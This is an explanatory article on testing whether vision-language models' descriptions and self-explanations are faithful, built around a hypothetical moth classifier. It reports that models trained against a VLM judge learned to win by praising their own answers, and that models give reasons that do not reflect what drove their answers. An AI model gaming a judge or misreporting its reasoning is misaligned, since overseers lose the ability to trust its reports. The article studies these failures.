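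Human votes are expensive, so Cheng and colleagues checked how well automatic judges reproduced them. The middle column below shows how often each judge made the same choice as a person, with a tie as a third option. The last column gives the Spearman rank correlation between each judge's ranking of the models and the human ranking.

| Judge | Agreement on single pairs | Correlation with the human ranking |
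|---|---|---|
| Another person | 68.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o, also given a human description | 62.7% | 0.943 |
| Always choosing the longer description | 58.5% | 0.710 |
| METEOR (word overlap with a human description) | 57.6% | 0.785 |
| CLIPScore (similarity of image and text vectors) | 32.5% | −0.574 |

GPT-4o disagreed with people on more than a third of the pairs but ranked the models almost as they did. This can happen because random errors cancel out over many votes. Suppose people prefer describer X to describer Y in 60% of pairs, and a judge reverses 30% of their choices at random. The judge still picks X in 54% of pairs (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). X still ranks above Y, but the gap shrinks from 70 Elo points to 28.

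Errors that favour particular models don't cancel out. METEOR's estimates of a model's win rate were off by 8.2 points on average and GPT-4o's by 4.4, which helps explain why METEOR's ranking was much worse than its agreement on single pairs would suggest.

A correlation of 0.943 therefore doesn't guarantee that GPT-4o can judge a single description of a moth. A correlation that high is also easier to get when the models differ greatly in quality. On pairs from the most closely matched models, GPT-4o agreed with people 55.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 62.0% of the time. Two versions of the same moth classifier might be at least as hard to tell apart.

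### Length, style and authorship

Always choosing the longer description came within 4.3 points of GPT-4o on single pairs, even though the students had been told to disregard length. Length may have swayed them anyway, or they may have preferred longer descriptions because these usually cover more of the picture, and the votes alone don't show which. Asking every model for the same number of words would remove most of the problem, though a model that naturally writes in short sentences may then pad its answer.

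Hiding the models' names does not fully conceal which model wrote a description. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, collected descriptions of 10,000 images from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, using three prompts per image. They then trained a small text classifier to identify which model wrote each description. It was right 99.53% of the time on descriptions of new images, compared with 25% for guessing.

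The differences go beyond favourite phrases. In tests on the first three of those models, accuracy stayed above 95% after another model had paraphrased the descriptions, and was still 92.86% when they were reduced to a list of keywords. Claude tended to emphasise lighting and atmosphere, Gemini the camera angle, and GPT-4o the main objects and their layout. Rewriting all descriptions in one neutral style, as *ArtSeek* did for its human raters, would therefore leave many of these clues in place.

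Human raters haven't had the classifier's training and may not recognise any of these models. But the naturalist's raters could quickly learn that one of two models writes short, flat sentences, and start voting on style instead of checking the wing. A rater who likes reading about lighting would also favour Claude in every pair, however many votes the naturalist collected.

### A small tournament for the moth classifier

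The naturalist needs to know whether label training changed her classifier's descriptions, so the most useful comparison is with the same model before training, not with the 14 VLMs in *CapArena*. Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *RubiCap* for VLMs they had trained to write better descriptions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On one collection of photographs, their best 7-billion-parameter model won 70.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if training made no difference.

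Another of their training methods rewarded models for high scores from a VLM judge that compared each description with a reference. The smaller models eventually learned to get high scores by praising their own answers instead of describing the picture. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, one of these models won only 7.8% of its comparisons with its untrained version. Label-only fine-tuning can't teach a model to exploit a judge, because it doesn't use one. But the naturalist would run that risk if she went on to train her classifier on a judge's votes.

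She could add two more entrants. Human-written descriptions would give the ratings a fixed reference point, as they did in *CapArena*. Descriptions that the classifier wrote for a black image would serve as an image-free control. If raters who see the real photograph prefer the description based on it over the control in only 55% of pairs, then seeing the moth adds only about 35 Elo points, and most of the description's appeal must come from general knowledge of moths or good prose. With 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error on that 55% is about 7 points, so the advantage could be due to chance.

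None of these ratings measures accuracy. If both descriptions mention a band that isn't there, one still wins. The naturalist could ask raters separately which description contains fewer false claims and which covers more of the moth. She would still need to check individual claims to find out how many are true.

### Ranking the photographs

A VLM's choices between images can reveal more than the scores it gives them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on 150 Chinese paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts, five for each type of painting, scored every painting of their type from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brush technique and composition. The same experts compared the paintings in pairs, which produced 45,900 judgements.

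The experts agreed more when they made comparisons than when they gave scores. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's choices into an Elo ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. W was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. Agreement was higher for the comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the difference remained when the researchers used equal numbers of judgements of each kind.

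Still, the comparisons couldn't show whether a painting was good or merely better than the others, so Zhao and colleagues anchored the scale with paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on. With these anchors, Elo and a version of Bradley-Terry that allows ties produced almost the same ranking (correlation 0.995). Without them, the two methods' scores differed substantially.

Qwen3-VL-8B showed a similar difference without fine-tuning. When it scored the paintings directly, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.504 with the experts' combined scores. When it compared every pair instead, Elo ratings computed from its choices had a correlation of 0.638. The researchers then trained the model to give scores that matched the order implied by its own choices on other paintings, which raised the correlation to 0.709 without human labels. The experts' combined scores also came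 partly from comparisons, which may favour this method. The trained model's correlation with the experts' plain average scores was 0.621.

*Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* found that eight experts' scores poorly predicted their direct choices between images. In its main test, ten experts judged each of 400 sets of about three artworks or photographs. The leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 26.5%, compared with 68.9% for human experts. The model passed a set only if it picked both the best and the worst image in each of three random orders.

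The 26.5% score mixes accuracy with consistency. A model could get it by giving the same answer in every order and being right on about 26.5% of the sets. A model that was right 64% of the time in each of the three orders, with independent errors, would score about the same, because 0.64³ is about 0.26. The first model would usually disagree with the experts, while the second would often agree with them but give inconsistent answers. A naturalist who ranks moth photographs by her model's choices should therefore report how often swapping the photographs changes the answer, separately from how well the ranking agrees with people.

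Swapping can also remove a constant preference for one side. The blog post *Molmo's Favourite Image* ranked 64 AI-generated pictures, mostly watercolour landscapes, by the choices of an untuned VLM, Molmo 7B-D, which leaned towards whichever picture was on the left. Let w_A and w_B be the model's underlying scores for two pictures, and b the advantage of being on the left. The model's score for "left" minus its score for "right" is then

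A on the left: w_A − w_B + b
B on the left: w_B − w_A + b

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels b and leaves 2(w_A − w_B), but only if b is the same for every pair.

After this correction, the model still had some circular preferences, preferring one picture to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. No single list of ratings can represent such a circle. These circles were mostly harmless, because they disappeared when the author ignored the weakest fifth of the preferences, but circles may matter more in other cases. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a single ordering was not the best predictor of language models' choices. The same might be true of a model that judged some moths by the band and others by the bark.

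### Checking what the model says it looks for

Suppose the naturalist's classifier says that it recognises species B by the pale band. She could show it pairs of photographs, ask which moth looks more like species B, and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the answers. However, a classifier trained to answer one photograph with one letter may cope badly with two photographs and a new question. The probability p that it gives to the label "B" offers a simpler route:

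strength = ln(p / (1 − p))

A photograph with p = 0.9 has a strength of 2.2, and one with p = 0.6 has a strength of 0.4. Ranking all the photographs by strength requires no comparisons and uses the task that the model learned.

She can then ask people to rank the same photographs by how clear the band is, and separately by how much bark is visible. She should use only photographs of species B, because the band and the bark are both correlated with the label, and across the two species both rankings would match the model's to some extent. Suppose that among 50 photographs of B moths, the model's ranking has a correlation of 0.1 with the clarity of the band and 0.7 with the amount of bark. With this many photographs, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.1, but not one of 0.7. The model's statement about the band would then look doubtful.

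Pairs in which the two features conflict are a better test. The naturalist could compare a B moth with a clear band, sitting on a leaf, with an A moth on bark. If the model gives the A moth the higher strength in 40 of 50 such pairs, it can't be relying mainly on the band. It might not be relying on the bark either, because photographs taken on bark may also be darker or closer up. The naturalist would have to edit the photographs to separate the effect of the bark from those of lighting and distance.

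An entomologist's ranking of the moths, from most to least typical of B, would show whether the expert and the model rank the same moths as most typical, but not whether they do so for the same reason. Parthasarathy and colleagues came closer to comparing reasons. They related overall choices between images to choices on single attributes, and found that models and people weighted the attributes differently.

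No published experiment appears to have collected both pairwise choices and self-descriptions from one VLM fine-tuned only on labels. The closest, Krol and McCormack's *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, used an untuned model, Qwen3-VL-8B. An artist made 1,500 comparisons among 100 abstract line drawings, and the model compared drawings of the same kind. For each pair, the model wrote one sentence describing each drawing and one explaining its reasoning, then chose a drawing or declared a draw. The researchers turned both sets of choices into rankings with Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

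The model did better when it had to write the descriptions and the reason before choosing, which is some evidence that the writing may have affected the choice. But the benchmark scored only the rankings, so a false description could have helped as much as a true one. One of the prompts also told the model to mark down dark blobs and messy noise. If the model gave dark blobs as its reason, it might only have been repeating the prompt. The naturalist should leave the band out of her question for the same reason.

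*Test-Time Reasoning Through Visual Human Preferences with VLMs and Soft Rewards* (2025) and *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) fine-tune VLMs on people's choices between images and have them reason in writing. These models are closer to the moth classifier because their training includes human judgements of images. But that training also rewards written reasoning that leads to the right choice, whereas label-only fine-tuning does not train the reasoning.

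Two benchmarks suggest that models can be good at choosing or at explaining without being good at both. In *AUV-Bench*, models could often tell which of two interfaces had been deliberately made worse, but they were much less able to say which design principle the worse one violated and where. The best model got the whole diagnosis right only 24.7% of the time. *AesCanvas* (2026) found the opposite pattern in models specialised for judging aesthetics. Their written critiques were competitive with those of other models on some measures, but every specialised model scored below 30% at judging whether an image suited a particular context. They answered yes to 59–77% of the yes-or-no questions, although yes was the right answer to only 38%.

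Researchers can also infer a model's preferences from its choices, without asking it for reasons. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) had nine untuned VLMs choose between versions of photographs of products, houses, job candidates and hotels. An image generator had changed details such as the lighting and background while keeping the subject the same, and some of these changes made a photograph much more likely to be chosen. The researchers then used an automated procedure to find what the successful changes had in common. Because these findings came from the models' choices, they could serve as an independent check on the reasons the same models gave.

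## Can someone else classify the image from the description alone?

A reader test measures whether a description contains enough information for someone to tell which of the two species a moth belongs to. A description can win most of its pairwise comparisons without this information. For example, raters might like "a softly patterned brown moth resting on rough bark", even though it fits both species.

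The naturalist asks her classifier to describe a photograph without naming the species. She then gives only the description to a person or a second model and asks whether the species is A or B. After a few hundred photographs, she counts how often the answer was right.

The reader also needs a way to match the descriptions to the letters. A field-guide entry for each species would help, but not with a difference the guide leaves out, such as the slight bend in the wing. The naturalist could instead supply labeled descriptions, but the reader might then learn an irrelevant pattern, such as the classifier writing longer texts about B moths.

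*CaptionQA* (2025) uses a similar set-up, in which a language model answers multiple-choice questions about an image from its caption alone. *CaptionQA* contrasts this with asking a model to rate the caption, because the model has to use the caption to answer the questions.

Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time, the reader is right 70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Then

share = (reader − chance) / (classifier − chance) = (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5

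The reader, using only the descriptions, achieves half of the classifier's above-chance performance. With 200 photographs, the margin of error on the reader's score is about 6 points, so the share could be from about 34% to 66%. A careless reader would also lower the share, so the naturalist should check how well the same reader does with descriptions written by an entomologist.

### Replacing images with text

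*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025) reports a reader test on shapes instead of classes. Untuned VLMs had to decide which of three shapes matched a fourth. In the text version, one model described each shape separately, and a second model chose the match from the descriptions alone.

On irregular shapes with varying rotation and texture, GPT-4o scored 79% from the images and 77% from the text. Guessing would score 33%, so the share is 0.96. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 58% from the images and 68% from the text, a share of 1.4. The share can exceed 1 because it compares two scores and doesn't measure information directly. Perhaps describing the shapes one at a time helped Gemini pick up more detail in each.

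The scores are not enough to support Eppel and colleagues' conclusion that the models' internal representations hold little relevant detail beyond what the descriptions contain. Shahgir and colleagues found that a VLM's internal vectors could distinguish squiggles much better than its answers did. The descriptions may therefore contain about as much detail as the model uses in its answer, but less than it has available. Training on labels could also widen the gap between image and text, if it teaches a classifier to use details it cannot describe.

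How much a description leaves out depends on the task. In *MindCube* (2025), replacing images with brief captions lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 7.83% for one model and 12.91% for another. More detailed captions reduced the loss only slightly.

A variant of the test works for rule statements. In *Verbalized Representation Learning for Interpretable Few-Shot Generalization*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2024) had an untuned VLM write down what distinguished pairs of photographs from different classes and what photographs from the same class had in common. A VLM then checked new photographs for each written feature, and a simple classifier chose the class from those results. With ten training photographs per class, the method beat fine-tuned models by 15 percentage points and human-labelled features by 20.

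So a VLM can write down differences that are useful for sorting images even if they aren't true. If the VLM tended to answer yes to "feathery antennae" whenever a moth was on bark, that phrase would also help the simple classifier.

### Leaked labels and stereotypes

A reader can score well even if the description contains nothing specific about the photograph. The most obvious cause is a leaked label, such as the species' name or a phrase that the classifier uses only for B. Suppose half of the descriptions leak the classifier's label and the rest are useless. The reader will be right 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of the time, the same score as in the earlier example.

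Stereotypes are harder to detect. If the classifier produces a typical description of B, the reader will choose B, even though none of the details came from the wing. The image-free control that swaps in another B moth can expose this. The naturalist could also show the reader four photographs of B moths and ask which one the text describes, since a stereotype would not help the reader choose among them.

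Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, showed related problems with text classifiers. They asked language models to read a text, such as a short biography, and predict which label a separate classifier had given it. The classifier was right on exactly half of the texts, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

The readers scored above 70% on several collections when they had only the text and the class names. To score that high, they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations of the classifier brought small gains for three of the four readers. For one group of professions, a reader did equally well whether the explanation associated dentists with teeth or contrasted them with professors and scholarship.

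Hiding the class names created another problem. When the classes were called Class_0, Class_1 and so on, the best "explanation" only stated which profession each number stood for. It beat all the real explanation methods tested this way, though it gave no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of leak as a baseline. In the naturalist's case, calling the species A and B doesn't prevent leaks if the descriptions use the real names.

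An earlier correction, from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), applies to readers who see both the input and the explanation. It first sorts explanations by whether the reader can predict the label from the explanation alone. It then measures how much each group improves the reader's predictions, and averages the two results:

LAS = (gain with leaking explanations + gain with the others) / 2

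If leaking explanations raise the reader's accuracy by 15 points and the others raise it by 3, the adjusted gain is 9 points. The plain average would be 13.8 points if 90% of the explanations leaked.

The naturalist can't apply this correction to her own test, because it treats every label that a reader recovers from the text alone as a leak, while her test counts it as a success. According to the paper, a leaking explanation isn't necessarily bad, since a good reason for a label often reveals the label.

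### Training explanations to match the answer

Tanji and Yamasaki (2025), in *Iterative Self-Improvement of Vision Language Models for Image Scoring and Self-Explanation*, trained VLMs to score photographs from 0 to 9 for aesthetic quality and then justify the score. They had human scores but no written justifications, so the model generated its own training texts. They inserted the correct score into the model's answer and let it continue with a justification, then did the same with a wrong score. Training made the first response more likely and the second less likely.

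The researchers also created pairs in which both responses gave the correct score, but one kept the justification written for the wrong score. These pairs taught the model to match its text to its score. They trained one copy of the model on each kind of pair, merged the copies, and repeated the process with new texts.

To measure consistency, GPT-4o rated how well each score matched its justification, from 0 to 4, without seeing the photograph. This is easier than a reader test because GPT-4o was given the score and didn't have to infer it from the text. The table shows results for LLaVA-NeXT-7B on AVA, a large collection of rated photographs.

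| Training | Rank correlation with people's scores | Consistency (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.446 | 3.36 |
| Scores only | 0.768 | 0.68 |
| Scores and justifications, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.702 | 3.13 |
| Full method, four rounds | 0.739 | 3.57 |

Training on scores alone, the setup closest to label-only fine-tuning, produced the most accurate scores, but Tanji and Yamasaki report that the model could no longer write meaningful text. A moth classifier with the same problem would fail a reader test regardless of what it had learned about moths. The full method avoided this problem but improved consistency only slightly, and on a second, smaller collection consistency barely changed (3.47 before and 3.48 after).

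A justification can be consistent with the model's score and still be wrong, because the score can be wrong too. In one example, the trained model called a photograph of a red rock formation breathtaking, and GPT-4o rated the consistency as excellent, but people rated the photograph only 3 out of 9. The model will also justify a score that someone else has inserted, as the researchers' method of making training data shows. They didn't test whether the justifications were faithful.

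In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, a second model influences the training directly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason in writing about which of two AI-generated images people would prefer. A frozen VLM, the listener, then read the reasoning without the final answer and gave a probability p that the correct image was better. The reward was

reward = format + 0.5 × correct + 0.5 × max(0, p − 0.5)

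Here "format" and "correct" are each 1 or 0. A correct answer in the right format earns 1.7 if the listener's probability is 0.9, but only 1.5 if that probability is low.

The listener raised accuracy only from 67.2% to 67.4% on the main benchmark, but from 72% to 76% on pictures from newer image generators. The share of answers that contradicted the reasoning, as judged by another language model, fell from 10.1% to 8.3%.

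The researchers also replaced the reasoning with the sentence "I have finished thinking." Accuracy fell from 76% to 70% for the model trained with the listener, but stayed about the same for the one trained without it (72% and 73%). So training with the listener seems to have made the answers depend more on the written reasoning.

The listener sees both images, so this still isn't a reader test. The listener can favour the correct image without the reasoning, much as the readers in Poché and colleagues' study could classify a biography on their own. The reasoning could also name the winning image before the final answer, which would leak the label.

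### Does explaining make the answer worse?

Asking for an explanation could change a model's classification. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four general-purpose VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B, without fine-tuning them. Each prompt contained one or five labelled images from each of two to four classes, followed by a new image to classify.

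The models gave either a label alone or a label with one of four kinds of explanation, ranging from ordinary sentences to statements in formal logic. Average accuracy fell steadily from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with formal logic. Most of the drop came from Qwen3-VL-8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The other three models together lost less than one point. Explanations in ordinary sentences barely lowered accuracy on average. The result is therefore mainly a reason not to require an unfamiliar format, especially from a small model.

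GPT-5 Thinking Mini then rated the explanations while looking at the new image. One rating, local discriminativeness, measured whether the explanation named features that separate the chosen class from the others. Its rank correlation with correct classification was 0.30–0.35 for the three less formal kinds of explanation and 0.21 for formal logic.

Better explanations thus tended to accompany correct answers, but they didn't necessarily cause them, because an easy image helps a model both classify and explain. Similarly, adding more classes lowered both accuracy and discriminativeness. With a correlation of 0.35, there were also many exceptions. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues mention a model that named a flower correctly but miscounted its petals.

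Local discriminativeness is close to what a reader test measures. "Brown, two antennae, on bark" can be true of a moth but too general for a reader to identify its class. But the judge had access to the image and the model's chosen class, so its ratings don't show whether a reader could have identified the class from the text alone.

### People learn from a network

The best test with human readers used photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network to tell male from female eyes, which ophthalmologists can't normally do. The network was a conventional image classifier that couldn't generate text, so people had to put the differences into words.

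The researchers studied heatmaps of the areas that influenced the network, along with retinal images altered to look more male or more female to it. They used these to list 14 possible differences between male and female eyes, such as a larger optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) in men. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs and found nine significant differences in the expected direction. When they tested those nine in another 400 photographs, five held up. The blood vessels in male eyes had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length. They also covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

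The finding of a larger optic disc looked convincing in the first set but did not hold in the second. The differences that did hold were smaller the second time. The gap between the sexes in the number of vessel branches, for example, shrank from 1.07 standard deviations to 0.27. The naturalist should likewise treat a rule statement from her classifier as a hypothesis and test it by measuring the wings in photographs that were not used to produce it.

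26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts looked at pairs of retinal photographs and chose the male eye. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the non-experts 52.0%, which is no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, the two groups scored 65.9% and 66.2%.

The network's results are roughly comparable to the viewers'. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random male eye as more male than a random female one, was 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. By the share formula, the viewers reached between 70% and 100% of its above-chance performance. An earlier network trained on about 1.8 million images did much better, with an AUC of 0.97. Ipek Oruç, who led the study, told the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute that the remaining errors point to differences nobody has found yet.

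It isn't clear how much of the viewers' improvement came from the descriptions. They saw the photographs throughout, and their training included illustrations and 50 practice pairs with feedback. They may have picked up some cues on their own, and no group practised without the descriptions to test this.

Delavari and colleagues think the similar scores are consistent with people having learned everything the network used, but people and the network could also reach similar accuracy using different features. The five differences do exist between male and female eyes in the test photographs, but the study didn't test whether changing them would change the network's answer.

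### Right for a different reason

A description can be enough to identify the class without mentioning the features the classifier used. Suppose the moth classifier gets its 90% accuracy from the bark alone, but its descriptions never mention bark. Instead, they describe every wing correctly, with a pale band for B and a plain edge for A. A reader with a field guide would identify every moth from these descriptions and so be more accurate than the classifier.

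The naturalist can learn more by comparing the reader's choice with the classifier's label instead of the true species. In this example, the choice and the label would agree on 90% of the photographs and disagree on all the classifier's mistakes, such as a B moth on a leaf that it labelled A but described as having a pale band. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend including extra photographs that the classifier mislabelled. If it had mislabelled half of the test photographs, agreement would fall to 50%, and it would be obvious that the descriptions don't account for the labels.

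High agreement on the mistakes wouldn't show that the descriptions are accurate either. The classifier might label a B moth as A because of the leaf, then write "plain edge" to fit that label, as Tanji and Yamasaki's models justified the scores inserted into their answers. The reader would recover the classifier's label every time from a false description. The naturalist would notice the band only by looking at the photograph.

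*Seeing in Words* (2023) instead uses a classifier that converts an image into words and then chooses the class from those words, so the label depends on the text. But if training rewarded only correct labels, even this kind of classifier could learn to write "band" whenever the image showed bark.

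## Does changing the described feature change the classification?

A reader may be able to identify every moth from descriptions that never mention what the classifier relied on. An edit test checks whether the classifier relied on the feature described. If the classifier labels a photograph B and the description cites the pale band as the reason, the naturalist removes the band from the photograph and sees whether the label changes.

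She records the model's label and stated reason for each photograph. She then edits only the feature given as the reason, for example by painting over the band in the colour of the surrounding wing. She checks that the band is gone and everything else looks the same. Finally, she asks the original question about the edited photograph in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may just repeat it.

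Suppose she does this with 100 photographs of B moths on bark, all of which the classifier labelled B with the "pale band" as the stated reason. Removing the band changes 8 of the labels to A. Keeping the band and replacing the bark with a leaf changes 71. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 4–15% and 61–79%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The stated reason is accurate, because the moths do have the band, but it isn't faithful, because the labels depended far more on the bark.

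Counting label changes can miss effects too small to change the label. If removing the band lowers the probability of B from 0.99 to 0.80, the label stays the same, but the strength ln(p / (1 − p)) falls from 4.6 to 1.4. The naturalist should also record the probabilities.

### When one edit isn't enough

The classifier may use several features that are each enough for a label, or features that matter only together. To tell these cases apart, the naturalist needs four versions of each photograph. The table shows how three imaginary classifiers would label them.

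| Version | Uses only the bark | Needs either feature | Needs both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band, on bark | B | B | B |
| No band, on bark | B | B | A |
| Band, on a leaf | A | B | A |
| No band, on a leaf | A | A | A |

If either feature is enough to produce the label, editing only one won't change it, and the naturalist could wrongly conclude that the classifier uses neither. If both are required, editing either one changes the label, so each feature looks decisive. This could happen if the classifier responded to a pale band against a dark background.

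The strengths s for the four versions show how far the features depend on each other:

interaction = (s with band on bark − s without band on bark) − (s with band on leaf − s without band on leaf)

Suppose removing the band lowers the strength by 3 on bark but by only 0.5 on a leaf. The interaction is 2.5, so the band matters mainly when the moth is on bark. The naturalist can also put bark behind A moths and count how many labels change to B.

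### Edits that change too much or too little

An edit can leave a smudge or an odd edge, and the classifier may respond to that instead of the missing band. The naturalist can check for this by painting over an equally large patch elsewhere on the wing. If that changes 7 labels, the 8 changes from removing the band are weak evidence that the classifier relies on the band. To run the same check for the background, she can replace the bark with different bark.

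Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used this kind of control on eleven VLMs without fine-tuning them. Their pictures contained something unexpected, such as an eagle instead of a parrot on a pirate's shoulder. They measured each model's preference for the correct answer over the expected one as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. In ten of the models, turning the unexpected object grey lowered this log ratio by 0.27 to 0.57 more than turning the rest of the picture grey. Greying an area of the same size elsewhere changed it by at most 0.13.

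An edit can also disappear before it reaches the model, because many VLMs shrink photographs first. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred full-size pictures, the blur had almost no effect on three models that shrink pictures to 224 or 336 pixels across. It did have an effect when they blurred the pictures after shrinking them. The naturalist should therefore inspect her edits at the size the classifier receives. If the band is invisible at that size even in the unedited photograph, the classifier can't have used it.

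A single run can also mislead. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models, argues that tests of this kind are poorly suited to written self-explanations, partly because a trivial edit such as removing a comma can change the output. This sensitivity is a good reason to use control edits and repeated runs, but it doesn't explain a difference as large as 8 against 71.

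### Editing what the model cites

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) automated much of this procedure. In Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT), a VLM answers a question about a picture and then explains its answer. A language model picks out up to two visible features that the explanation cites, such as the oval shape of a ball, and writes instructions for an image editor to change them one after the other.

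To check each edit, other models outline the object that should change. A program then corrects for small shifts and compares the original and edited pictures. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside have changed. These limits are loose, since an edit can pass even if more than a quarter of the background changes. Still, on 128 edits, the program's results matched one human checker's 89.8% of the time and another's 95.3% of the time.

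The VLM then answers and explains again. A language model judges whether the new answer fits the edited picture and whether the new explanation relies only on things still in the picture. The VLM passes if both are true.

Changing a described feature doesn't always have to change the classification. If a VLM recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it can still answer "car" after the headlights are removed, but its explanation must no longer cite them. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) used an earlier version of the method, which assumed that changing a feature cited as decisive had to change the output. It also didn't check whether edits stayed within the intended area.

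The 2026 test set has 300 questions: 160 about everyday scenes, 80 about driving and 60 about the position and orientation of objects in space. The table shows the share of tests that each model passed. None of the models was fine-tuned for the study.

| Model | All | Everyday scenes | Driving | Spatial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 61% | 65% | 43% |
| GLM-4.6V | 57% | 60% | 54% | 38% |
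| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51% | 51% | 65% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 47% | 54% | 47% | 24% |
| Pixtral-12B | 47% | 46% | 56% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 46% | 55% | 22% |

In one failure, the editor replaced a rugby ball with a round football, but the model still answered "rugby" and cited the ball's oval shape. Explanations generally failed more often than answers. After one edit, 62% of Gemma 3's answers passed but only 46% of its explanations did, so it sometimes updated its answer but still cited the old feature.

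Small differences in the table may not mean much, because Gemini's score fell from 60% to 54% when GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3 as the model that extracted the features and judged the results. The automatic judgements still seem reasonable. Two people agreed on 88 of 100 tests, and the automatic judge matched them on 83 of those 88.

Ding and colleagues note that a pass doesn't prove that an explanation reflects the model's internal process. Suppose the moth classifier relies on the bark. After the naturalist removes the band, it still classifies the moth as B, but its explanation now mentions feathery antennae. If the judge accepts antennae as evidence for B, the classifier passes, even though neither explanation mentioned the bark. The naturalist should therefore edit the bark too.

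The edited pictures might also be useful for training, but there is no evidence yet that training on them makes explanations more faithful. Ding and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL-8B and 48 driving pictures, asking how many axles a vehicle had. Before training, the model was right on 69.0% of the original pictures but only 34.5% of the edited ones, and its loss on the edited ones was four times as high. The edited pictures were clearly harder, so the model may have had more to learn from them. In the examples shown, its attention maps looked more concentrated on the axles after training, but the researchers didn't repeat the test of its explanations.

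### Influences the model leaves out

EDCT edits only what a model cites, so it can't find an influence that the model doesn't mention. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead added an irrelevant picture to a coding task, measured its effect, and then checked whether the models reported it.

Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to write code that visits every item in a branching data structure, using either recursion (a function that calls itself) or iteration (a loop). Without a picture, neither model ever used recursion. When the researchers added a picture of a red heart and told the models to look at it, both used recursion every time. Random noise and ordinary photographs had no such effect, and describing a symbol in words often had little or none.

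The models' written reasoning did not reliably reflect this influence. For symbols that changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of recursion by at least 10 percentage points, the model dismissed the symbol as irrelevant in 71.5% of its reasoning texts and treated it as relevant in only 25.0%. With 20 solutions per symbol, a 10-point change is only two solutions, so some of these apparent influences are probably due to chance.

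GPT-5.4 often made the opposite mistake. When a symbol had no effect, 74.7% of its reasoning texts still attributed an effect to it. The instruction to look at the picture may have encouraged this. When the prompt didn't mention the picture, GPT-5.4's reasoning never mentioned it, even when the picture changed its choice.

These models had no label-only fine-tuning and were writing code instead of classifying images. But bark could influence the moth classifier in much the same way, while the classifier's explanation mentions only the wing.

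Edits can also test whether a model's answers match the rule it states. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, asked five untuned VLMs how much of an object must be a given colour for it to count as that colour. They then coloured line drawings in steps, from 0% to 100%, and asked what colour each object was. GPT-5 mini's answers contradicted its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a strongly associated colour. In one case, it gave a threshold of 50% and described the apple as mostly white, but still called it red.

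People also called objects coloured when the coloured share of the drawing was well below their stated thresholds. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people overestimating how much of the drawing was coloured, whereas the VLMs could estimate it accurately. When the drawing had no colour, four of the VLMs still named the object's usual colour in 15–25% of cases, which people never did. The naturalist could similarly fade the band in steps to test whether the classifier follows any rule it states about the band.

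### Asking the model which edit would work

The naturalist could ask the classifier what would have to change for it to answer A, instead of choosing the edit herself. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven language models on text-only tasks. In one task, a model used a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether the house cost more than $1.5 million. It then proposed changes to reverse its prediction.

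The researchers had each model's prediction for every possible combination of features, so they knew the smallest change that would work. They could then calculate how far a successful proposal overshot:

excess distance = distance to the proposed input − distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction

When the models were free to propose any change, their proposals nearly always worked but were much larger than necessary. To get a higher price, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house available, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. This is like telling the naturalist to replace her B moth with a typical A moth on a leaf. The label would probably change, but she wouldn't learn whether the band or the bark was responsible.

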